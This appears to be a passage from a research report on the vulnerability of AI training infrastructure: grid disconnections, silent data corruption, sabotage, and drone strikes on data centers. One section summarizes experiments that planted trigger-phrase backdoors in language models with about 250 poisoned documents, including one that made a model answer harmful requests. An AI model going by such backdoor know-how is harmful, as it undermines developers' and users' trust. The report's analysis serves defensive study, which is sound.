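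Disconnecting from the grid early makes sense for the operator, because computing equipment tolerates only small voltage changes, customers expect it to keep running, and the backup power is already there. Most of the harm falls on other users of the grid. If many nearby sites disconnect during the same voltage dip, a large amount of demand disappears within seconds, and the grid has more power than it can use.

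In July 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid within seconds after a fault on a transmission line. *EasyRider* says that grid operators had to take emergency measures to prevent widespread outages. Bashir and colleagues report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compared the event to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant. Unlike the loss of a plant, however, the disconnection left the grid with too much power.

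A larger event followed in the same region on July 22, 2026. In *Large Load Risk*, Henry (2026), chief engineer of the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, reports that numerous data centers switched to backup power after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. Demand fell by roughly 3,000 MW, and the frequency jumped across the Eastern Interconnection, the shared grid of eastern North America. Automatic controls restored normal conditions but took longer than usual. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, also put the loss at 3 GW. Two days later, Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported 3.8 GW and called it the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and neighboring states. Based on the averages that Bashir and colleagues list for PJM, 3.8 GW is about 4 percent of demand, compared with 1.6 percent for the 2024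 event.

Neither event shows that AI training was damaged. The sites were data centers of all kinds, and neither Henry nor Bashir and colleagues mention an interrupted training run. "Offline" in these reports means that the sites disconnected from the grid, and a server on backup power may keep working throughout. A training site without batteries for its GPUs, such as Microsoft's newer Fairwater campus, would be more exposed, because a deep enough dip would stop the job.

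The same loss could have been far worse in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid. *EasyRider* cites a warning from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW of data center demand at once could destabilize the whole system and trigger cascading blackouts. The 2026 Virginia loss was larger, but the Eastern Interconnection was big enough to absorb it.

### The rules in 2026

NERC has found many such losses since 2022, in both the Eastern Interconnection and Texas, and planning studies had not predicted them. Responses to its first alert, issued in September 2025, showed that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for what NERC calls computational loads, which include AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers.

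A stronger warning, a Level 3 alert, followed in May 2026. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains the April draft, which calls it only the third alert of its kind. It asks grid companies to take seven steps:

- collect detailed technical data from data centers for use in their models
- study at least once a year how much more of this load each area can take
- repeat their safety studies when a data center grows or changes its settings
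- test new sites before they go into service
- make sure that an ordinary line fault doesn't cut off other customers
- install instruments that record how sites behave during a disturbance
- set up direct communication between control rooms and data centers

Grid companies had to report their progress by August 3, 2026, but the draft says that NERC will not penalize a company for skipping the steps. NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because data centers are not yet registered with it. It therefore cannot directly compel a data center operator to share its settings, though the local grid company can require them as a condition of connection.

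Texas has gone further with ERCOT's rule NOGRR282, which Henry describes as recently adopted. The rule defines the voltage and frequency disturbances that large computational loads must ride through. It also covers how they return to normal operation, because thousands of megawatts coming back at once can be as disruptive as losing them. A NERC working group wants to use the rule as a baseline for the rest of the country, with local adjustments.

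Mandatory national rules will take longer. NERC was due to file its first standards for computational loads by the end of 2026, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered it to submit a plan for further standards by March 31, 2027. When Henry wrote, the working group was still drafting the request that would start work on a ride-through standard. A filed standard isn't binding until the Commission approves it, so in December 2026 ride-through requirements still depended on regional rules and individual connection contracts. PJM, where both large events took place, was only considering a requirement in August.

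### Smoothing the swings

In Ko and Zhu's northeastern model, cutting the data centers' power swings by 50 to 90 percent reduced the oscillations considerably more than making the generators dampen them more strongly. This favors fixing the problem at the data centers, where engineers have three main tools.

| Method | Result | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs filler calculations when chips would idle | Can hold power as high as the chip's rated maximum and slows training by less than 5% | Real GPUs | Wastes energy, and a fault in the filler can crash the training job |
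| Power floor built into the GPU | Held power at or above 65% of the rated maximum | Real Nvidia GB200 chips with an artificial workload | Wastes energy |
| Same, with the floor at 90% | Used 10.5% more energy | Simulation based on a real training job | Still leaves a swing of at least 20% |
| Battery and filter in the rack | Limited changes to 10% of rated power per second and used 19% less energy than filler calculations | 10-kilowatt prototype | Needs extra hardware in every rack |

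The first three rows come from Choukse and colleagues. The 20 percent in the third row is the gap between the chips' highest possible power floor, 90 percent of rated power, and their lowest possible cap on short peaks, 110 percent. If a power company allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the GPU settings alone could not meet the limit.

The last row comes from Jensen and colleagues. Their rack battery charges when the chips' power drops and discharges when it rises, so the grid supplies a slowly changing average. The battery reacts through its own circuits instead of waiting for software, which can take up to a second to detect the change. The 19 percent saving is a weak result because it comes from an old server with two GPUs. The limit on how quickly grid power can change is better supported, because it follows from the circuit's design and the prototype stayed within it throughout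 the tests.

The group's second paper shows how large the battery has to be. Let $S$ be the size of a sudden change in the rack's power, and suppose that the supply from the grid closes a fraction $\omega$ of the remaining gap every second. The fastest change on the grid side is then $R = \omega S$, and the battery has to absorb or deliver

$$E = \frac{S}{\omega} = \frac{S^2}{R}$$

When the power draw of a 140-kilowatt rack drops by 80 percent, it falls by 112 kilowatts. With $\omega = 0.1$ per second, as in the prototype, the battery needs to store only 0.31 kilowatt-hours, about as much as three large laptop batteries. But it must absorb the full 112 kilowatts, so in practice this power requirement determines its size.

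If every rack limits its rate of change to a given share of its rated power, the whole site stays within that share too, but at a large site this can still allow a fast change in megawatts. At a 1,000 MW site, the same settings would let the load change by 80 MW per second, as fast as 160 of the large gas turbines compared earlier can follow together. The batteries would need to hold 2.2 megawatt-hours in total. A limit of 2 MW per second would require 89 megawatt-hours, forty times as much.

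For that reason, Choukse and colleagues recommend using batteries in the racks to handle the constant power swings during training, and the GPUs themselves to limit the rarer large changes at the start and end of a job. Some grid operators want to make limits on power swings a condition of connection. Alberta's operator proposed such a limit in a 2025 draft that the Stanford group cites.

Batteries can also be installed at the site's substation, but equipment inside the site is then still exposed to the power swings, and a single failure would remove protection from the whole campus rather than from one rack. Smoothing can also slow recovery. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, a smoothing mechanism prolonged the pause.

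### What this means for security

A fault on someone else's power line miles away can temporarily shut down even a well-guarded campus. On its own, this gives a saboteur limited leverage over AI development, because without physical damage the training run can resume once the power is stable, and a delay of even several hours matters little. Damage to electrical equipment that takes a long time to replace would matter more.

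A site can also harm the grid. Researchers claimed in July 2026 that attackers could use rented computing workloads to disturb power systems. Whether or not this would work in practice, the accidental events in Virginia show that suddenly losing data center demand can affect half a continent. An intruder who controls a large campus could therefore endanger people who have nothing to do with AI, so its security matters to the grid operator as well as the developer.

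To protect the grid, Choukse and colleagues propose a monitoring system that detects dangerous oscillations and can slow the chips or, as a last resort, disconnect parts of the site. Such a system could also stop a training run by mistake or on an intruder's command, so it needs at least as much protection as the cluster itself.

Backup power creates a similar conflict. A site that switches to its own batteries at the first voltage dip protects its servers, but if enough sites switch at the same time, they can turn a brief fault into a blackout. They would then need backup power for much longer, and at some of the largest AI sites backup power does not cover peak demand.

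## Could a run be corrupted without anyone noticing?

A chip can return a wrong number and keep working. This is called silent data corruption, and the training software uses the wrong number like any other. When a chip fails completely or the power dips, by contrast, the run stops and the developer knows that something is wrong.

### How one wrong number spreads

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes lasting faults of this kind to defects that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Many of these defects cause errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs, so a chip can pass a test and miscalculate an hour later. The error can be huge; in one of the paper's examples, a flipped bit turns 3.141 into 3,248.

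Memory chips use error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal and repair small errors in stored data. But these codes don't help if the error happens during the calculation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. The memory then stores a result that is already wrong.

The replicas average their gradients at every step, so the error doesn't stay on one chip. If one of $N$ replicas has an error $e$ in its gradient, every replica changes its weights by the wrong amount:

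$$\Delta w_{\text{error}} = -\eta\,\frac{e}{N}$$

Averaging across twelve replicas almost eliminates an error of a few percent in one of them, but not an error of a factor of a million. Because all replicas apply the same average, their copies of the model remain identical, so comparing the copies afterward doesn't reveal the error.

Developers limit the damage by clipping. If the overall size of the gradient $\|g\|$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, the software multiplies the whole gradient by $\tau/\|g\|$. This prevents a very large change to the model's weights, but it shrinks the correct parts of the gradient as much as the corrupted ones. If a corrupted value overflows to infinity, the factor becomes zero, and every replica loses its work for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues observed the zeroing on a single GPU and inferred its effect on a cluster without testing it.

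### How often it happens

Six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 record came from silent data corruption, or one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) repeats that count. Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimates one event every week or two in its own training.

Newer figures are higher. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 37 numerical interruptions over about 74 days, a period estimated from its usual rate of interruptions. That is one every two days. Some were "not a number" errors, which occur when a calculation has no valid result and are much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. Meta doesn't say how many were silent. In one silent case, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighboring weights, out of two trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They found the faulty server by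 working out which machine held those weights.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the most precise figure. During the Gemini 2.5 training run, Google repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps because something looked suspicious, and 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, so about one step in 6,700 was corrupted. If a step took 20 seconds, as on Meta's largest cluster, a corrupted step occurred about every day and a half.

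All of these numbers count only the corruption that somebody eventually found, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount.

### Which faults training absorbs

LLM-PRISM is the largest study of how lasting chip defects affect training. Tyagi and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated defects in the circuit design of the H100 and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then took the patterns that the chip's own checks had missed and reproduced them in software while training two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, on 16 GPUs. Each of the 7,664 completed training runs had one faulty GPU, which produced errors at a fixed rate. That rate varied between runs, from one step in a thousand to every step.

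The results for the smaller model depended on the number format, which determines how many bits the chips use for each number and how large the numbers can get:

| Number format | Final model within 1% of normal | Final model off by more than 1% | Run crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

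The percentages measure how well the final model predicts text, which varies by up to 1 percent even between healthy runs. A crash delays the developer, but a model that finishes training slightly worse than it should could reach users. Runs with 8-bit numbers almost never produced such a model, because faults either did no harm or ended the run.

Rare faults had little or no measurable effect in two studies. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable effect when errors occurred in up to 1 percent of steps, and damage only from 5 percent upward. Even with an error in every step, the typical 16-bit run ended close to normal, with a score of 28.58 instead of 28.54 (lower is better), but the worst 5 percent of runs scored above 192. Altenbernd and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model with 60 million weights. Its prediction error after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults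 in 1 percent of steps, 4.77 with faults in 10 percent, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

By this measure, the Gemini 2.5 run's rate of one corrupted step in 6,700 was far below the dangerous level. But the rate was so low partly because Google removed faulty chips within minutes. A defective chip that stays in the cluster for weeks could corrupt many more steps.

The damage also takes different forms. In some runs the prediction error jumps and then recovers, while in others it jumps so often that training stalls. The error can also creep upward without any jump, or look normal throughout while the weights drift further and further from those of a healthy run.

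It is unclear whether such a drift does harm. Ma and colleagues tested this on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they miscalculated. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. The prediction error was nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. The drift was about equally fast on most servers, even though some made far more miscalculations than others. This suggests that the faults only pushed training onto a different path, as any small disturbance might. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with seven billion weights, the results from most of the faulty servers were as good as those from healthy ones, and the differences were no larger than those caused by shuffling the training data.

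In the one severe failure, the prediction error on a faulty server shot up shortly before the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question in a reading test wrong. Other servers had similar jumps earlier and recovered. A developer would notice a score of zero immediately.

Tyagi and colleagues' results on drift are less reassuring. Some of their models had normal prediction errors but did worse on a reading test and a pronoun test. That is only two tests on a very small model, so the evidence from real faulty servers seems stronger.

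The size of a jump is also a poor guide to the damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that some faults caused large changes that soon faded, while others were barely visible at first but left the model permanently worse. A developer who watches only for jumps will miss some of the most harmful faults.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than a frontier model. A larger cluster averages over more chips, which dilutes some errors, but a longer run also gives small errors more time to add up. No published test shows which effect is stronger. Another problem is that many older experiments flipped single bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in a modern GPU that took more than three million simulator hours. When a simulated fault flipped bits, it usually flipped more than one, and the errors formed regular patterns.

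### Doing the calculation twice

The most dependable way to find a wrong calculation is to repeat it and compare the results. This works only if healthy chips always produce exactly the same number, which they normally don't. Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and fast software doesn't keep that order fixed. Deterministic training keeps the order the same on every run, so any remaining difference indicates a fault.

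Meta uses this method to examine one server at a time. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several speed optimizations to use it, and they don't say how much this slowed training. Google's system works during the training run, immediately repeating any step that looks suspicious and comparing short fingerprints of each chip's intermediate results. Google reports that this finds a faulty chip within a few minutes. In earlier large runs, finding one could take many hours, and engineers then had to redo all the steps that might be corrupt. Repeating 0.25 percent of the steps would add less than four hours to a sixty-day run, not counting any slowdown from making training deterministic.

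Google's system repeats a step only if something looks wrong, so it can miss corruption that leaves the usual measurements normal. Ma and colleagues suggest checking constantly instead, with an extra replica that repeats one replica's work at each step, taking the replicas in turn. In a cluster with twelve replicas, like the one in Meta's largest test, this would take about 8 percent more hardware and check each replica once every twelve steps. A fault that occurs in every step would be detected within four minutes. One that occurs in a thousandth of the steps would go undetected for about 12,000 steps on average, or nearly three days, but faults that rare seem to do little harm.

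Cheaper methods exist, but their evidence comes from small models:

- Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a step when the weights suddenly change by an unusual amount. This slowed training by about 1 percent and brought the prediction error back to normal in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Without it, each fault cost 30 to 40 steps of progress. At 20 seconds per step that is 10 to 13 minutes, about as much as a crash costs on Meta's largest cluster.
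- Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculations whose errors are hardest to see later, and monitor the rest. This slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.
- Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the multiplications, but these didn't detect the errors reliably.

### When someone does it on purpose

The usual effects of random faults are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do, because the attacker can aim for the rare bad outcomes.

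Corrupting a run through the hardware requires tampering with equipment, and the result is hard to control. In LLM-PRISM, a fault was much more likely to do nothing or crash the run than to leave a slightly worse model. Such an attack also degrades the model rather than making it behave as the attacker wants. Repeating the calculation on other chips can expose the corruption, and the developer can then return to a checkpoint from before the damage, losing anywhere from minutes to weeks of training.

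Changing the training software gives an attacker more control, and repeating a calculation won't reveal the change because both calculations use the same altered program. One change can also reach the whole cluster, much as a single firmware bug disabled drives on many of Meta's servers. The defense is to control who can change the code and to review their changes, which doesn't depend on how reliable the chips are.

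The third route is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Rerunning the computation wouldn't reveal this either, because the chips process the bad text correctly. The attacker may not need access to the cluster, since much of the training text comes from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the main experiment on how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of backdoor because they don't contain the phrase.

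The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were just as vulnerable, even though they were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

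If 250 documents were also enough for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, like that of Llama 3, about one token in 36 million would be poisoned. But that dataset is nearly 60 times as large as the largest in the experiment, so this is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training data. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also didn't test complex behavior, such as an AI agent sabotaging certain tasks, which is much harder to learn than producing gibberish.

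So the experiment shows that a huge dataset doesn't by itself protect a model from poisoning, but it doesn't show that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a frontier model. The result is also unrelated to the fragility of training clusters, because poisoned text would affect a model just as much if its cluster never failed.

### Telling an attack from an accident

Suppose someone secretly causes extra failures in a cluster that already fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If failures are independent, the daily count typically varies by $\sqrt{80}$, or about 9. An attacker who adds 10 percent causes 8 more failures a day, which is within that normal variation, so the operators could not detect the attack from a single day's count.

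Over 30 days, the operator expects 2,400 failures, give or take 49, and the attacker adds 240. The increase is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2400}{\sqrt{2400}} \approx 4.9$$

standard deviations, far too much for chance. By then the extra failures have cost about 40 hours of training if each one takes ten minutes, or 12 hours if Meta's faster recovery works as planned.

But real failures are not independent. Meta's 37 numerical interruptions came from seven servers, about five per server. If all failures came in groups of that size, the typical variation would be 2.3 times as large, and the same increase would be only about two standard deviations. Failure rates also change for innocent reasons, such as a software update or a batch of new servers, so even after a clear increase the operator would know only that something had changed.

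Counting interruptions also does not detect corruption that does not interrupt the run. To find that kind, a developer has to repeat calculations, test the model, and check the code and data.

Finding the faulty part may not show whether it was sabotaged either. Some of the servers that Ma and colleagues studied passed their initial tests and began to miscalculate only after use, so a chip that goes bad in service is not suspicious in itself. This ambiguity helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it is a problem for any state that hopes to use covert sabotage as a deterrent, because a victim who blames a bad chip won't see the fault as a warning.

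No publicly documented case exists of someone deliberately and covertly corrupting a frontier training run. Meta and Google attribute the silent corruption they have described to faulty hardware, and the poisoning results come from experiments. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful attack would leave few signs, and a developer that noticed one might keep it private, as OpenAI did when it chose not to tell the authorities about its 2023 intruder.

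## How easily could a site be put out of action for months?

When a server fails, a standby machine replaces it and the training run resumes within minutes, but no company keeps a standby building. If a fire or an attack destroys the large equipment that powers and cools a site, the site may stay down until a manufacturer delivers a replacement and crews install it.

### Why repair time matters more than the first damage

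The computing capacity that an operator loses is

$$L = f \times T$$

where $f$ is the share of the site's chips that stop and $T$ is the time until they run again. A fault that stops every chip for ten minutes costs ten minutes of the site's output. One that stops a tenth of the chips for six months costs about 18 days of output, or 2,600 times as much, although it looks smaller at first.

Crews can repair the building while they wait for parts, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

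$$T \approx \max(T_{\text{building}},\ T_{\text{parts}}) + T_{\text{installation}}$$

With a spare on site, $T_{\text{parts}}$ is close to zero. Without one, it depends on the manufacturer's order book.

Operators choose their number of spares with accidents in mind. Suppose a site has ten large units, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and keeps one spare. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more units fail in the same year is only 0.4 percent, so a second spare looks like a waste of money. That calculation doesn't apply to a fire, a flood or an attack, which can destroy several units at once.

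### How long replacements take

The best public data are for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the site. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives average waiting times for 2021 and 2024, and Power Magazine published the consultancy's averages for the second quarter of 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter times. The longest figure comes from PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026).

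| Date | Equipment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | about 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | about 120 weeks |
| Spring 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks |
| Spring 2025 | Step-up transformers for power plants, average | 144 weeks |
| Around 2026 | Most power transformers | over 12 months |
| Around 2026 | The largest power transformers | over 24 months |
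| May 2026 | High-capacity units, longest wait | 4 years |

The figures differ partly because some are averages, some are minimums and one is a maximum. In all of them, a large transformer takes more than a year to arrive, and often more than two. The main reason for the long wait is demand. US orders for substation transformers rose by 116 percent between 2019 and 2025. Supply may now be catching up. Rystad Energy expects factories with an annual output of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (roughly, gigawatts) to open in 2026, with the largest share in the United States. Smaller transformers have already become easier to get.

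These waiting times apply to a new order that joins the back of the queue. After a disaster, an owner might borrow a unit, buy one from a delayed project or persuade the manufacturer to prioritize its order, so the site could recover much sooner than the average waiting time. But no owner can count on that, especially if several sites need the same equipment at once.

### What Gladstone AI claimed

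*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how cheaply someone could disable an AI data center. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers. In November 2024, former special forces operators joined them on a tour of a data center that housed AI clusters to look for weaknesses.

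Harris and Harris concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. The estimate combines answers from at least two people. One operator said that destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long recovery would take, the site's security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least." The $30,000 figure seems to be for a different attack, for which they give no separate recovery time.

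Both people knew their subjects well, so the estimate is worth taking seriously. But outsiders can't check it, because the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris left the component and the method out of the public version. Leaving them out was responsible, since real sites may still have the weakness.

The estimate is also an untested expert judgment about a hypothetical attack. It assumes that the attack succeeds, without giving a probability of success. It doesn't seem to include the cost of scouting the site, training people or escaping afterward. It is based on a visit to one site, although Harris and Harris found that security varied widely between data centers. They also say that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, so the estimate may already be out of date for sites that have them.

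There is little independent support for this. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes an unsuccessful attack on another data center that would have shut it down for months. But he heard this from the Harris brothers, who named neither the company nor the attacker. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the outside expert in the article, agreed that China's intelligence services outmatch AI companies' defenses, but he was talking about espionage, not sabotage. The long waits for transformers make a six-month outage plausible, but they aren't evidence of how much an attack would cost.

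The price may not matter much anyway. If a company writes off a $2 billion site evenly over five years, each day of downtime wastes

$$\frac{\$2\ \text{billion}}{5 \times 365} \approx \$1.1\ \text{million}$$

or about $200 million in six months, before any cost of delay. That is 6,700 to 10,000 times the claimed cost of the attack. Even if the true cost were $3 million, the damage would be 67 times as large. A state could easily afford either sum, so its decision would depend on the chance of success and the risk of retaliation. The low price matters more for small groups, which might find $20,000 but not $3 million.

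### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Harris and Harris say that many critical data center components are on back order for years, and that Chinese companies are almost the only makers of some of them. Their first worry is that China could withhold replacements. They expect China to prioritize its own AI projects, and would see unexplained delays in deliveries to American companies as a sign of this.

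Such a sign would be hard to interpret. Average waiting times for transformers more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, and surging demand is enough to explain much of the increase. Harris and Harris acknowledge that buyers would probably blame any deliberate delay on ordinary shortages. Overall trade figures also don't show how much power China has over the US transformer supply. Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports made up 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, but this includes imports from every country.

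The second worry is that someone could tamper with equipment before it reaches the site, either to spy on the owner or to disable the equipment later. Harris and Harris are particularly concerned about baseboard management controllers, small chips on a server's main circuit board that monitor temperature, power and faults. These controllers keep working when the server is switched off, and they have deep access to its hardware. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of them. A flaw in such a common part could affect many servers at several companies at once, and adding more servers of the same design would not help.

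The evidence that anyone has tampered with such equipment is much weaker than the case that it is possible. Harris and Harris state as a fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained hidden electronics, but they cite a Christian Broadcasting Network news story, not a technical investigation. In their published discussion of server controllers, they give no example of a compromised one and argue only that China has good reason to target ASPEED and has probably begun to.

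Attacks through software suppliers, by contrast, have already happened. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, a newsletter from spring 2026, describes attacks on software that AI companies use, in which hackers installed backdoors on developers' computers. Google linked one of the largest to North Korea. These attacks show that hackers can get into AI companies through their suppliers, but they did not involve the power, cooling or server hardware of a training site.

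A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the raw materials to installing every component. Hardly any commercial site could do that. It is more realistic to buy important parts from several suppliers, so that one compromised product can't disable everything. Harris and Harris recommend this for server controllers, along with an American-made alternative that is simple enough to inspect.

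### What happened to Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Iran's strikes on three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 give a better idea of repair times than any estimate. According to Amazon's account of the first days, quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to stop intruders, but these can't stop a drone.

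Few computers seem to have been damaged. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, summarizes an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. At one site that took a direct hit, the attack put 14 racks out of action and affected five more. But the structure was badly damaged, water had come in and the cooling had failed, so replacing the 19 racks would not have been enough to reopen the site.

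At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months. In September, it still had no completion date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. By late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, Amazon had not restored its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). It was replacing equipment in the Emirates and did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data in both countries.

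Part of this delay is specific to the war. Iran attacked again in March and April, which interrupted repairs and caused new damage. Crews needed safe access to the buildings, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* says chip shortages could also hold up repairs. The same damage would probably be fixed faster in a country at peace. But an enemy willing to strike a data center once may well strike it again, so the Gulf case is a reasonable guide to what would happen in a war.

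Amazon had planned for the loss of a site. It divides each region into at least three zones, far enough apart that a local fire or power failure should affect only one, but within 100 kilometers of each other. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that the drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates. Customers with copies of their data in other parts of the world did much better than those who relied on the neighboring zones. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported a full recovery the next day.

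These sites served cloud customers such as banks and delivery companies, so the strikes show how long a building takes to repair but not how a training run would be affected. A developer might find it harder to move a frontier training run than Careem did to move its services, because a training run can't use spare servers almost anywhere the way a delivery app can.

### What happened to Russia's training machines

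Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex in October 2026 come closer to an attack on a training cluster. Yandex is a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, a cloud business and many consumer services, and trains its own AI models. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers over the previous month, and that President Zelensky called the Yandex strikes a tit-for-tat response.

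Drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga partly, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Yandex uses three supercomputers to train AI models. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) places two of them in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir, so the sites housing all three shut down within four days.

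Yet Yandex announced on October 26 that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, where they would go on training language models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, and it did not say when the machines would run again. Still, its account shows how a site can be disabled without its computing capacity being destroyed. If the chips survive, the owner can either repair the building or move them elsewhere, so the outage lasts only as long as the faster option takes.

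Moving is much easier for Yandex than it would be for a frontier developer. Its three supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips from several years ago, and their combined benchmark result is about 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations per second). An A100 can reach at most 19.5 teraflops in that kind of calculation, so they must contain at least 2,600 chips, and probably no more than several thousand. A developer that lost a site like Colossus 2, with the capacity of more than a million newer chips, would struggle to find another with enough free power and liquid cooling.

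Yandex's other services recovered faster than Amazon's in the Gulf. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that the main ones were back by the end of October. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, and restored access to more than 97 percent of its cloud customers' data. But Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who expected infrastructure repairs to take months or years. Both accounts can be true because Yandex could restore many services from other sites without repairing the damaged ones.

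After the second strike, an analyst at the Russian firm T-Investments pointed out that Yandex could shift work to its remaining data centers, but that continued attacks would remove this option. The third strike came a day or two later. On October 18, a drone also hit a data center of VK, another Russian internet company, but VK said its services continued as normal.

### Threats and domestic attacks

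Iran has threatened more targets than it has struck. In late March 2026, the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it regarded as possible targets. One was G42, the Emirati company that leads the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans a Stargate site. Iran later threatened that site as well. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament renewed the threats, this time against any government or firm in the region that gives money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

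The threats may already be affecting where companies build. The Emirates are considering spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country and putting some data centers underground. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity, but by September 2026, more than a year after announcing its plans, it had not signed a lease. The sources don't show that Iran is the reason. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, although insurance has become much more expensive.

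After an Indianapolis city councilmember voted for a data center, someone shot at the councilmember's house and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS," according to the Center for AI Safety. The shooting did not damage a data center, and a single case can't show how likely American opponents of data centers are to try to disable one.

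## How long would sabotage delay a country's AI development?

The delay caused by sabotage is how much later a country reaches a given level of AI capability than it would have without the attack. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Every estimate depends on assumptions about how the country would respond, and experts disagree about those assumptions far more than about how long it takes to restart a training run or repair a building.

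### From minutes to years

| Loss | Time to recover | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted run | Minutes | A spare machine and a recent checkpoint |
| Corrupted run | Days to weeks | How soon the developer notices, and the age of the last clean checkpoint |
| Disabled site | Months | Repairs and the delivery of large equipment |
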